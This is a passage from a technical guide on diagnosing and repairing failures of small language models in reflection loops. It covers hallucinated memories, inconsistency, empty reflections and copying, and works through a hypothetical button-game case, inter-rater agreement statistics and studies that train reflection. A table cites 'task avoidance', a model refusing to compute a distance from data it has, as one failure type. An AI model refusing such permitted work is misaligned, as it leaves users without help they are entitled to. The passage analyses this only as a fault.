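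The order of the third and fourth tests matters less. One compares the reasoning with the log and the other with the output, so neither depends on the other's result. Starting with the log takes less work because a program can do most of that check.

Copying is the last explanation to consider because deleting the history to test for it also deletes any false memories. If the model then stops repeating itself, either copying or false memories could have caused the repetition. Researchers can still compare the four histories before reading any reflections, since this only requires counting presses. But they should label a run "copying" only after the other explanations have failed.

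If a run fails either of the first two tests, the diagnosis can stop there. Otherwise, all four remaining tests are worth running, even if the first finds a false claim, because that claim may be harmless.

### Failures that look alike

A reflection that contains a stock phrase can still be a hallucination. If a model writes "I have reviewed my past choices carefully, and A gave 6 in round 3" when A never gave 6, the sentence is a hallucination, although its empty opening makes it look like formalism, especially if the model writes it every round. Asking for more specific reflections wouldn't help, because the false part is already specific.

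The opposite mistake is to treat an uninformative reflection as a false one. *Honest Lying* also examined Reflexion logs from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In 121 of 218 reflections from memories that had stopped changing, the agent described the symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without identifying which requirement it had missed. *Honest Lying* counts this as a form of confabulation. But the agent may well have clicked the wrong item, in which case the statement is true but gives the agent little to act on.

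Repeated actions are even harder to interpret. Gumaan's agent repeated itself most when the harness deleted its failed calls, so repetition alone doesn't show copying. The table shows what should happen to a repeated press of A under three explanations, assuming the payoff table stays in the prompt throughout.

| Change to the prompt | Copying of past presses | Empty reflections | False memory about A |
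|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the presses and the reflections | Repetition falls | Little change | Repetition falls |
| Remove only the reflections | Little change | Little change | Repetition falls |
| Correct the false payoff and keep the rest | Little change | Nothing to correct | Repetition falls |

Empty reflections fail to correct a model's existing preference for pressing A, and they don't cause that preference. "Formalism" therefore explains why the loop brought no improvement, but not where the bad choice came from.

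### One label or several

Studies differ on how many errors to record for each run. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) allows several error types per sample, and *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, allows several per failed run. Recording several errors preserves more information, but the categories can overlap. *OSReward* puts repetitive action loops under reasoning errors and repeated work under memory errors, so two annotators could label the same repeated click differently.

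How failures are counted can also distort the totals. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text adventure games, counted every repeated step in a loop as a separate failure to use feedback. By that rule, a model that presses A for 30 rounds because of one false memory has 30 failures.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a two-stage procedure that would also suit reflection loops. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from. They then assigned one category to the earliest failure it didn't recover from. The full list keeps overlapping problems visible, and the single label identifies what to repair first.

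### The first error and the decisive one

The first error in a run may be harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore look for a decisive error, one whose correction would turn failure into success. Let $\tau$ be the run, $\tau^{(t)}$ the same run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ equal 1 for failure and 0 for success. Step $t$ is decisive if

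$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)})=0$$

If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label.

This definition assumes that once a step is corrected, the later actions are correct too. Taken literally, that makes almost any early mistake decisive, because a run with no later mistakes will usually succeed. Barke and colleagues describe a run from the same dataset in which the agent recovered from the labelled error by switching tools and got stuck only later, after inventing a file path. *DeFA* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge how the run would continue from the corrected state, but the model still has to predict the outcome.

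In a reflection loop, the harness can correct one step and let the model continue by itself. For a game that ends in a total payoff, the effect of the correction is

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff} \mid t \text{ corrected}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff} \mid t \text{ unchanged}]$$

The label goes to the earliest error whose $D_t$ exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Each average requires many reruns because random sampling can change the outcome of a single game.

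Reruns also show whether an error is likely to recur. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes committed failures, where a model settles on a wrong path early and may repeat the same wrong answer, from persistent uncertainty, where its answers vary. The paper tested models from 2 billion parameters upwards and found the patterns it predicted in the token probabilities in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. If a model invents a payoff in one rerun out of 20, the invention may explain that run but probably not why the loop keeps failing.

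### How far readers agree

Suppose two people read the same 100 reflections and label each as empty or not empty.

| | Second reader: empty | Second reader: not empty |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: empty | 30 | 10 |
| First reader: not empty | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 reflections, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. Each reader calls 40% of the reflections empty. If they assigned their labels independently at those rates, both would say "empty" 16% of the time and both would say "not empty" 36% of the time, for a total of 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieve:

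$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 100 reflections, the 95% range is about 0.42 to 0.75, so the readers clearly agree more often than chance but still disagree too often for a single label to be reliable.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both readers said "empty" for 2 reflections and "not empty" for 78, with ten disagreements each way, they would again agree on 80, but the agreement expected by chance would be 79% and kappa would be only 0.05.

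Barke and colleagues obtained an average kappa of 0.89 when three annotators labelled 30 runs using nine categories. They settled ambiguous cases with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A similar checklist is easy to write for reflections, with questions such as "Does it mention a payoff?" and "Is that payoff in the log?" The task was harder for Zhang and colleagues, whose three experts had to choose the most serious of several mistakes and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

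Even perfect agreement between the two readers wouldn't prove that a reflection was empty, because nobody can tell from the text whether it affects later choices. A swap test on some of the reflections that both readers call empty would help check this.

Language models have been less reliable judges. GPT-4o found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases with the best method Zhang and colleagues tested. In tests by Barke and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the right category in 46% to 66% of runs with the help of automated checks, depending on the type of task. Stronger models have since replaced both. In one run, GPT-5 mistook a symptom for the cause. The agent had falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the missing file, but GPT-5 attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

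A model may be especially poor at judging its own work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at criticising its own reasoning than that of other models. DeepSeek-R1 is a large model, but the result is still a good reason not to have a small model label its own reflections.

Totals across runs may be more trustworthy than labels for individual runs. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, all three judging methods correctly identified which agent in a team had caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about single runs. The methods had only four agents to choose from, so this is modest evidence.

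### A complete case file

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has played nine rounds of the button game. The first six gave the payoffs used earlier: A 2, B 5, A 3, C 1, B 4 and A 1. The log for the next three rounds reads:

| Round | Reflection | Button | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "I have reviewed my past choices. A gave 6 in round 3, so A can pay the most." | A | 2 |
| 8 | "I have reviewed my past choices carefully. A gave 6 in round 3, so A can pay the most." | A | 1 |
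| 9 | "I have carefully reviewed my past choices. A gave 6 in round 3, so A can pay the most." | A | 3 |

The near-identical reflections suggest formalism, the repeated presses suggest copying, and the 6 suggests a false memory. To find out which matters, the tester freezes the game just before the button press in round 9. At that point A averages 1.8 and B averages 4.5. The tester then samples 50 presses for each version of the prompt. Every version includes the payoff table but omits the words "so A can pay the most", to keep the model from simply following its earlier conclusion.

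| Test | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable output | Looks for a valid button in all nine responses | Finds one each time, and it matches the button the harness pressed |
| Ability | Replaces the reflections with an accurate summary of the payoffs | B 41 times, A 6 times, C 3 times |
| False claims | Compares the reflections with the log, then changes the 6 to 3 in all of them | A paid 3 in round 3; presses of A fall from 44 to 9 |
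| Output against reasoning | Shows the original round 9 reflection to a reader who can't see the payoffs or the button | The reader chooses A, as the model did |
| Content | Deletes the opening sentences | A 43 times |
| Content | Restores them and changes the claim to "C gave 6 in round 4" | C 38 times |
| Copying | Replaces the reflections with a plain list of past presses | A 8 times |

The model can do the task, and its output follows from its reasoning. The opening sentences are empty, since deleting them barely changes the choice, but the claim about the 6 strongly affects it. Copying the presses doesn't explain the repetition, because the plain list leads to only 8 presses of A. Copying the letter from the reflections doesn't explain it either, because the corrected versions mention A just as often.

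The tester classifies the failure as hallucination, starting in round 7. To check that this was the decisive error, the tester reruns rounds 7 to 9 many times from the first false claim. The model scores 11.5 points on average when the harness corrects the claim in round 7 and 6.9 when it doesn't, so $D_7$ is 4.6. The tester records rounds 8 and 9 as repeats of the same error, and the empty opening as a minor fault.

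This verdict would not hold if the model had still pressed A about 44 times after the correction. The 6 would still be false, but it would no longer explain the choice. The most likely cause would then be that the model copied the letter A from the reflections, since the plain list had little effect.

### Classifying by outcome

*Instruct-of-Reflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reflection only by what happens to the answer. Reflection is redundant if a right answer stays right, drifting if a right answer becomes wrong, and stubborn if a wrong answer stays wrong. Anyone with an answer key can apply these labels to thousands of cases without reading the reasoning.

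They also followed answers over several rounds and counted questions on which a model kept changing its answer without ever getting it right. Such changes and drift together made up 89% of cases for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, even though the loop ran the model's programs and showed it the results. Small models aren't always this unstable, as Chen and colleagues' results with newer ones show.

Two of the published examples are both cases of drift, but the first is a hallucination and the second an inconsistency. The first problem asks how many flats are empty in a building with 15 floors of 8 flats, three quarters of them occupied. The model's program correctly returned 30.0, but in its reflection the model claimed that 30.0 wasn't a whole number and switched to integer division, which gave 120. In the second example, the model wrote that a honey bee can sting a human only once, then answered "true"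 to the question of whether it can sting more than once.

A successful outcome can also hide a faulty reflection. In a problem about the price of a pair of boots, the model's first program subtracted five dollars instead of adding them. The model wrote in its reflection that this code was correct, but its revised program added the five dollars and got the right answer. If a harness saved that reflection, the prompt for later attempts would include the false claim that the first program was correct.

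A redundant reflection isn't necessarily formalism, since a sound check of a right answer also leaves it unchanged. According to He and colleagues, about 67.8% of the reflections in their sample were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. That figure combines empty reflections with mistaken ones, and the researchers had selected solutions likely to contain errors.

### Eight failures inside a dialogue

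Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) offer a more detailed classification in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*. They gave eight models travel problems, such as calculating a ticket price, both in isolation and inside a conversation with a customer. They then examined cases where a model was right in isolation but wrong in the conversation. This works like the ability test, because the model has already solved the same problem with the same data.

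The table matches their eight types with the three categories. Only one of the models, Qwen3 4B, was small, and most of the examples come from larger ones.

| Failure type | Example | Nearest of the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | Gives a total of £780, then lists costs that add up to £840 | Inconsistency, or hallucination if the model invents data to support its answer |
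| Self-contradiction | Offers a 21:39 departure as the last train to arrive before sunset at 21:18 | Inconsistency |
| Task avoidance | Refuses to work out a distance from coordinates it has | None |
| Heuristics and templates | Answers "Yes, it is" to nearly every question about direction | Formalism, loosely |
| Hallucinated data | Lists an open restaurant as closed | Hallucination |
| Rule inversion | Charges 60% of the price after a 60% discount | None, if the facts are right and the model applies them backwards |
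| Boundary failure | Recommends a restaurant that closes at 18:00 to someone who needs it open until 18:15 | Inconsistency, if the model states both times correctly |
| Constraint drift | Changes "at least an hour" to "at least a moment" | Hallucination about the task |

This scheme covers refusals, shortcuts and misapplied rules, which the three categories miss. But the models in that study weren't reflecting on earlier attempts, so the scheme has no label for a reflection that has no effect or a false memory that persists across rounds. The outcome labels show when reflection turns a right answer into a wrong one, which a reader looking only at the reasoning could overlook.

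### Failures outside the three categories

A run can fail for reasons other than hallucination, inconsistency and formalism. A model might write "A has paid out three times and B only twice, so A is more reliable" and press A. The counts are true, the choice follows from the reasoning, and the reflection is specific and may well influence the next round, but the choice is still bad because the model used a poor rule. The ability test should detect this if the model applies the same rule when given an accurate history without its own reflections.

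Other failures start outside the model. *Diagnosing with Insights* has a category for prompts that lack essential information, and *OSReward* has one for failures the agent didn't cause. A faulty evaluator or a payoff missing from the log would belong in these categories.

A practical set of labels needs "unreadable", "unable", "copying", "sound but unused" and "other" alongside the three main categories. The "other" cases are worth rereading once there are more than a handful. If 15 out of 100 runs are labelled "other" and 12 of those show the same poor rule, that rule should have its own label.

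## Choosing a repair that fits the failure

The diagnosis narrows the choice of repair by identifying which part of the reflection loop has failed. The table lists a sensible first repair for each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Link to restore | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answer | From answer to harness | A higher token limit or a simpler answer format |
| Unable to do the task | From accurate record to good choice | A tool or a larger model |
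| Hallucination | From record to reasoning | Facts and failed actions that a program extracts from the log |
| Inconsistency | From reasoning to output | A rule that computes the choice from the model's estimates, or training on coherent decisions |
| Formalism | From reflection to later attempts | Checks that run as code, as in Huang's final harness, or training the reflection |
| Sound but unused reflection | From reflection to later attempts | A rule in the harness that enforces the lesson |
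| Copying | From feedback to next attempt | A short description in place of the failed action's text |

A successful repair supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because most repairs change several things at once. Suppose the tester replaces the reflections about A's invented 6 with a list of averages from the harness, and the model starts pressing B. The false memory may have been the cause, but perhaps the model couldn't calculate averages, or perhaps the shorter prompt helped. If this repair works 80% of the time when a false memory is the cause and 50% of the time when something else is, one success raises confidence in the diagnosis from 50% to only about 62%.

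Measuring the fault as well as the score helps show how a repair worked. After a repair for hallucination, false claims should become rarer and payoffs should rise. If only the payoffs rise, the repair worked some other way. A repair can also fail even when the diagnosis is right, if a second fault remains. In *Honest Lying*, the agent stopped forgetting which object it needed but still failed most of its tasks.

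### Checking answers from outside

A reflection loop that changes right answers to wrong ones needs a better way to decide which answers to revise. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) studies that decision separately from the revision. A verifier judges the model's answer, and a refiner writes a critique and a new answer only if the verdict is "wrong". The experiments used Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, though the latter is slightly too large to count as small here.

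They also trained each model on its own critiques to make it a better refiner. The model compared its wrong solutions with correct ones and explained the errors. A program discarded badly formed critiques, and the researchers then kept only those that led the model to a correct revision. For Gemma on GSM8K, 4,623 of 52,669 critiques remained. The trained refiner had to write critiques without seeing a correct solution.

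The table shows Gemma's results on GSM8K. "Answer key" stands for a perfect verifier.

| Verifier | Refiner | Answers revised | Revisions that ended in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained to verify | Untrained | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Answer key | Untrained | 63.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma, trained to verify | Trained | 27.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4 | Trained | 63.4% | 17.1% |
| Answer key | Trained | 63.7% | 17.4% |

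With the answer key, every revised answer was wrong beforehand, so multiplying the two percentages gives the gain in accuracy. It is 11.1 points with the trained refiner but only 1.3 with the untrained one. (The other verifiers also sent some right answers for revision, so this calculation doesn't work for them.)

The verifier, rather than the refiner, is the main bottleneck, as the paper concludes, but only once the refiner has been trained. Even a perfect verifier did little for an untrained Gemma. When the answer key was used to identify wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, the untrained refiner corrected 22.4% of them. Each question has five options, so switching to another option at random would have corrected 25%.

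Gemma gained an average of 8.3 points across five tests with GPT-4 as the verifier and a trained refiner. But a system that can use GPT-4 to check every answer could also use it to produce the answers, so any test of this repair should include GPT-4 answering directly as a comparison. An outside verifier makes more sense when it is a program that takes little compute, such as a unit test.

Small models can also be trained to verify solutions better than they did in 2024. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models trained to check their own solutions judged them much more accurately, and that this skill carried over to other models' solutions. Training them only to produce solutions did little to improve their ability to judge them.

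Another approach is to discard a rejected answer instead of revising it. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) does this using a memory of lessons from a stronger model. The small model answers each training question several times. When every answer is wrong, GPT-5-mini explains the mistake, corrects the reasoning and states a general principle, which the harness stores.

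The small model answers each new question and checks its answer against lessons from similar questions. If it judges the answer wrong, or its uncertainty is high, it starts again with the lessons in the prompt but without the rejected answer, so it has no failed attempt to copy.

When an answer key replaced the model's own check in one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.9% over nine tests, compared with 73.3% for three rounds of Reflexion and 69.1% for the best of three fresh answers. Some of the tests have yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. On the five tests with open-ended answers, the averages were 73.3%, 68.9% and 64.9%, in the same order.

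The lessons evidently added something that fresh attempts didn't. But a larger model wrote them, so the gain doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can write useful lessons for itself. Because of the answer key, these scores also don't show how well the model can decide when to start again.

### Training the reflection

If the swap test shows that reflections have no effect, training may make them more useful. It may also just make the model better at the task, in which case the score rises although reflection contributes no more than before. To tell these apart, the tester can take a fixed set of failed first answers and let the model retry them with and without reflection, before and after training. Let $R$ be the accuracy with reflection and $P$ the accuracy of a plain retry. The improvement due to better reflection is

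$$(R_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{after}}) - (R_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{before}})$$

Researchers seldom measure all four. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested the plain version of a prompting method by keeping the model's candidate answers and removing only the reflections on them. Reflection helped on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about 4%.

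#### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to write better reflections. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the answer. If it is right, nothing more happens.
2. If it is wrong, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with this reflection in its context.
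4. If the retry succeeds, the training software rewards the tokens of the reflection and no others.

The software uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. If reflection $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its tokens get the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight reflections on one failure and two of them lead to a successful retry, for a reward of 1 each. The average is 0.25, so the two successful reflections get a weight of 1.73 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.58 and become less likely. The tokens of the answers get a weight of zero. The aim is to teach the model how to reflect, without directly teaching it the answers.

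The tasks were function calling, where the model must choose a software tool and fill in its parameters, and Countdown, where it must write an equation that reaches a target using each given number once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten combinations of model and task. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of failed first answers that the retry corrected.

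| Task and model | Before training: first try | Second try | After training: first try | Second try | Failures corrected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 4.5, 15.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 | 9.2, 14.9 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 2.5, 9.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 3.3, 8.4 |
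| Function calling, Qwen2 7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 8.9, 18.3 |
| Function calling, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 17.1, 19.8 |

The paper's headline gains, 34.7 points on Countdown and 18.1 on function calling, are the increases in 1.5-billion-parameter models' second-try scores after training. Most of the improvement already appeared on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. On Countdown, the smallest model's first-try score rose by 28.9 points.

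The errors on Countdown suggest that learning to reflect mostly taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow the rules of the puzzle. Before training, 73.7% of its first answers used numbers that weren't allowed. Afterwards, only 34.3% did, while the share that used the right numbers but missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general, but that should have raised scores on other tests too. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly moved, and the same 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 59.4% to 58.0% on GSM8K.

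After training, the retries also corrected a larger share of failures. This could be because the reflections improved or because the model got better at Countdown, which would also help it on retries without reflection. The experiment didn't include retries without reflection, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The method needs a model that can already do the task sometimes. The researchers dropped models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters because those models could barely answer or reflect. Llama 3.2 3B failed to learn self-correction for function calling.

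#### Learning from successful reflections

In *ReflectEvo*, Li and colleagues had small models write 460,000 reflections on their own wrong answers, then trained the models on them. Training only on reflections that had led to a right answer raised Llama 3 8B from 52.4% to 71.2% on tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tests.

The untrained model's accuracy rose from 38.2% on the first try to 52.4% after a plain retry ($P_{\text{before}}$) and 51.0% after a retry with reflection ($R_{\text{before}}$), so $R_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{before}}$ was −1.4 points. The trained model reached 71.2% with reflection ($R_{\text{after}}$), but the paper doesn't report its accuracy after a plain retry ($P_{\text{after}}$).

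The first answers can't explain this gain, because an untrained copy of the model wrote them in every case. But the training examples contained corrected answers as well as reflections, so the second model may have learned the tasks rather than how to reflect. Training on questions and answers without reflections produced 61.6% on the first try. Two other versions trained the model to prefer some reflections over others and reached 63.0% and 59.6% on the second try. These results are better evidence for reflection because the model wasn't trained on the corrected answers.

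Results on other tasks varied. The version that reached 71.2% on BIG-bench lowered second-try accuracy on programming problems from 45.8% to 29.6%. Training on either logic questions or BIG-bench improved results on the other, but training on programming problems made both worse.

The model retried answers selected using an answer key. When the untrained model chose which answers to retry on the logic questions instead, the score for the version of the training behind the 71.2% result fell from 43.8% to 32.8%. Scores for three other versions changed by less than two points. Anyone without an answer key should therefore test the whole loop, including the decision to retry.

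#### Training in two stages

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model on critiques of its own solutions, keeping only critiques that reach the right answer. They call this self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT). They then apply reinforcement learning with effective reflection rewards (RLERR), in which a stronger model scores the reflections for qualities such as truthfulness and specificity, and the training also rewards right answers.

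The table shows average accuracy on four maths and science tests. The researchers ran the second stage on only two models because they had limited computing resources.

| Model | Before training | After SCFT | After RLERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 42.0 | 42.5 | – |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 58.5 | 61.7 | 65.1 |

The fine-tuning barely changed the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reinforcement learning added 3.4 points for the one model that received it. Each score is for a single long answer that contains its own reflections, so the scores don't show whether the reflections or the rest of the answer improved.

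The paper's measure of effective reflection doesn't settle this either, because it is the share of all reflective phrases that occur in correct answers. If every answer contained ten such phrases, the measure would equal accuracy, so it would rise whenever the model solved more problems, even if the phrases had no effect.

In a more direct test, the 7-billion-parameter model had to correct another model's answers to 30 AIME competition problems. Seven of those answers were already right. Before training, it corrected one wrong answer and spoiled two right ones. After SCFT it corrected four and spoiled one, and after RLERR it corrected nine and spoiled one. McNemar's test gives $z=2.53$ for the RLERR result, so that net gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

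Yet this model would have done better by ignoring the drafts. After both stages of training, its accuracy was 50.0% when it corrected drafts, but it averaged 63.1% when it solved the AIME problems from scratch. The gap was larger for the untrained model, which scored 20.0% when correcting and 55.6% when solving.

#### Lessons that stay useful without being in the prompt

In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to act in simulated environments. After each episode, the model scores how much of the task it completed and writes a lesson. The score adds to the training reward if it beats the best earlier success rate on that task. The harness stores the lessons and adds relevant ones to half of the later training attempts.

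The results for Qwen on WebShop help separate the effects:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO training | 66.9% |
| The same with a different way of adding up rewards, no reflection | 74.7% |
| RetroAgent, without lessons in the prompt at test time | 77.1% |
| RetroAgent, with lessons in the prompt | 82.3% |

About half of RetroAgent's 15.4-point gain over ordinary training is therefore available without reflection. Lessons in the prompt add about 5 points at test time. The 2.4-point difference between the second and third rows is within the variation between training runs. Training with the progress scores but no lessons reached 79.7%, so reflection may also be useful as a source of rewards. Swapping in lessons from unrelated tasks would show how much the content of the lessons matters.

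Choosing lessons poorly can cancel their benefit. When the harness picked lessons only by their similarity to the current task, average success fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, although results varied widely between runs. Performance improved when the harness also considered how well each lesson had worked before and tried rarely used ones.

The same study describes a way to reduce hallucination without training. GPT-4o judged that 8.8% of the lessons from failed episodes and 15.1% from successful ones contained invented content. When the model compared a failed episode with a successful one before writing the lesson, these rates fell to 3.8% and 11.9%. In the button game, the harness could show the model a low-scoring game next to a high-scoring one.

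### Reflection from several standpoints

When training isn't possible, restructuring the prompts may help. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) have a model examine each problem from three standpoints. From the objective standpoint, it lists the facts and constraints; from the subjective standpoint, it describes how a reasoner might see the problem and be misled; and from the conceptual standpoint, it states the principle involved. It also notes where each pair of standpoints diverges, then combines the results into a summary and answers from that.

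A second model, gpt-4o-mini, judges the summary from the same three standpoints. Its verdicts determine, by a fixed rule, whether to stop, expand the summary, refine it or start again, for at most four cycles. The judge's reasons go into the next prompt, so the first model receives feedback from outside.

With this method, five models beat their direct answers in 19 of 27 combinations of model and task. Only two of the models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, are known to be small, and they beat their direct answers in 10 of their 17 combinations. Six of those 10 involved versions of one task, in which people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what.

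| Task | Qwen2.5 3B: direct | With reflection | Llama 3.2 3B: direct | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps with five objects | 14.0 | 21.2 | 14.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 36.9 | 38.9 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Causal judgement | 49.2 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| ExploreToM (what characters believe) | 66.3 | 55.4 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 32.2 | 28.6 | 33.4 | 28.0 |
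| Sorting words | 16.0 | 14.8 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 31.7 | 28.6 | – | – |

In the direct version of the swapping task, the model had to name the final owner without writing down the swaps. The summary let it record who held what after each swap. Ordinary step-by-step prompting would do the same, but the study didn't test it. The extra cycles added little here, since Llama had already reached 40.0% with five objects after one pass. Some of the other gains are tiny, such as Qwen's two points on GPQA, which amount to four questions.

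Reflection lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM because the summaries often included only the moving of an object. Many of the questions ask where one character thinks another believes the object to be, and the answer is often the place where it started, because the characters left before anyone moved it. On questions with at least two levels of belief, one pass of reflection lowered Qwen's accuracy from 33.6% to 23.3%.

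Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare methods using equal computing power. One pass takes 13 model calls before the one that produces the answer, and further cycles add more. Qwen's MMLU-Pro score rose slightly to 32.8% with one pass but fell below its direct score with the full procedure, so more reflection isn't a safe default. Someone trying the method with a small model should start with a single pass and compare it with step-by-step prompting.

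### When to drop reflection

Reflection has to earn its cost. Where a checker can recognise success, a reflection and a retry take two calls to the model, which could instead pay for two fresh attempts. If a fresh attempt succeeds on a share $q$ of the questions that the model has failed, and those questions are about equally hard, two fresh attempts will solve

$$1-(1-q)^2$$

of them. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B corrected 9.2% of its failures on Countdown by reflecting. Two fresh attempts would match that if $q$ were only 4.7%. The model solved 31.7% of all the puzzles on its first try, so its rate on the ones it failed could well be higher than that. Sampling each failed puzzle another ten times would give a good estimate of $q$, and it takes less work than designing a better reflection prompt.

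Without a checker, the harness can take a majority vote over fresh answers, which helps if the right answer is the most common one. If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, neither voting nor more attempts will help much. The harness then needs to supply new information or use a different model.

A larger model is the better choice when the small one fails the ability test. On competition maths, Llama 3 8B reached at most 23.6% on its second try after the reflection training in *ReflectEvo*, while the 70-billion-parameter version without that training solved 40.8% on its first. On BIG-bench, however, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.2%, compared with 67.0% for the larger model after a plain retry. Training a small model can therefore be worthwhile for a narrow, repeated task with reliable feedback, but the larger model is safer for varied work.

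The larger model may take no more computation than repeated calls to the small one. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 14 calls to a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much as one call to a 42-billion-parameter model if all the answers are the same length. The larger model needs far more memory, though, which may rule it out on a single computer.

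Fresh attempts are less useful in the button game, because the model can't take back a press. It could sample several choices before each press and take the most common one, but if it misreads the record, that would only make it choose A more consistently. For the model that invented the 6, the simplest repair is to delete the written reflections and have the harness show the number of presses and the average payoff for each button. If the model then presses B about as often as it did with an accurate summary (41 times out of 50), written reflection can add little. It is worth restoring only if it raises total payoffs in games that the tester didn't use for the diagnosis.
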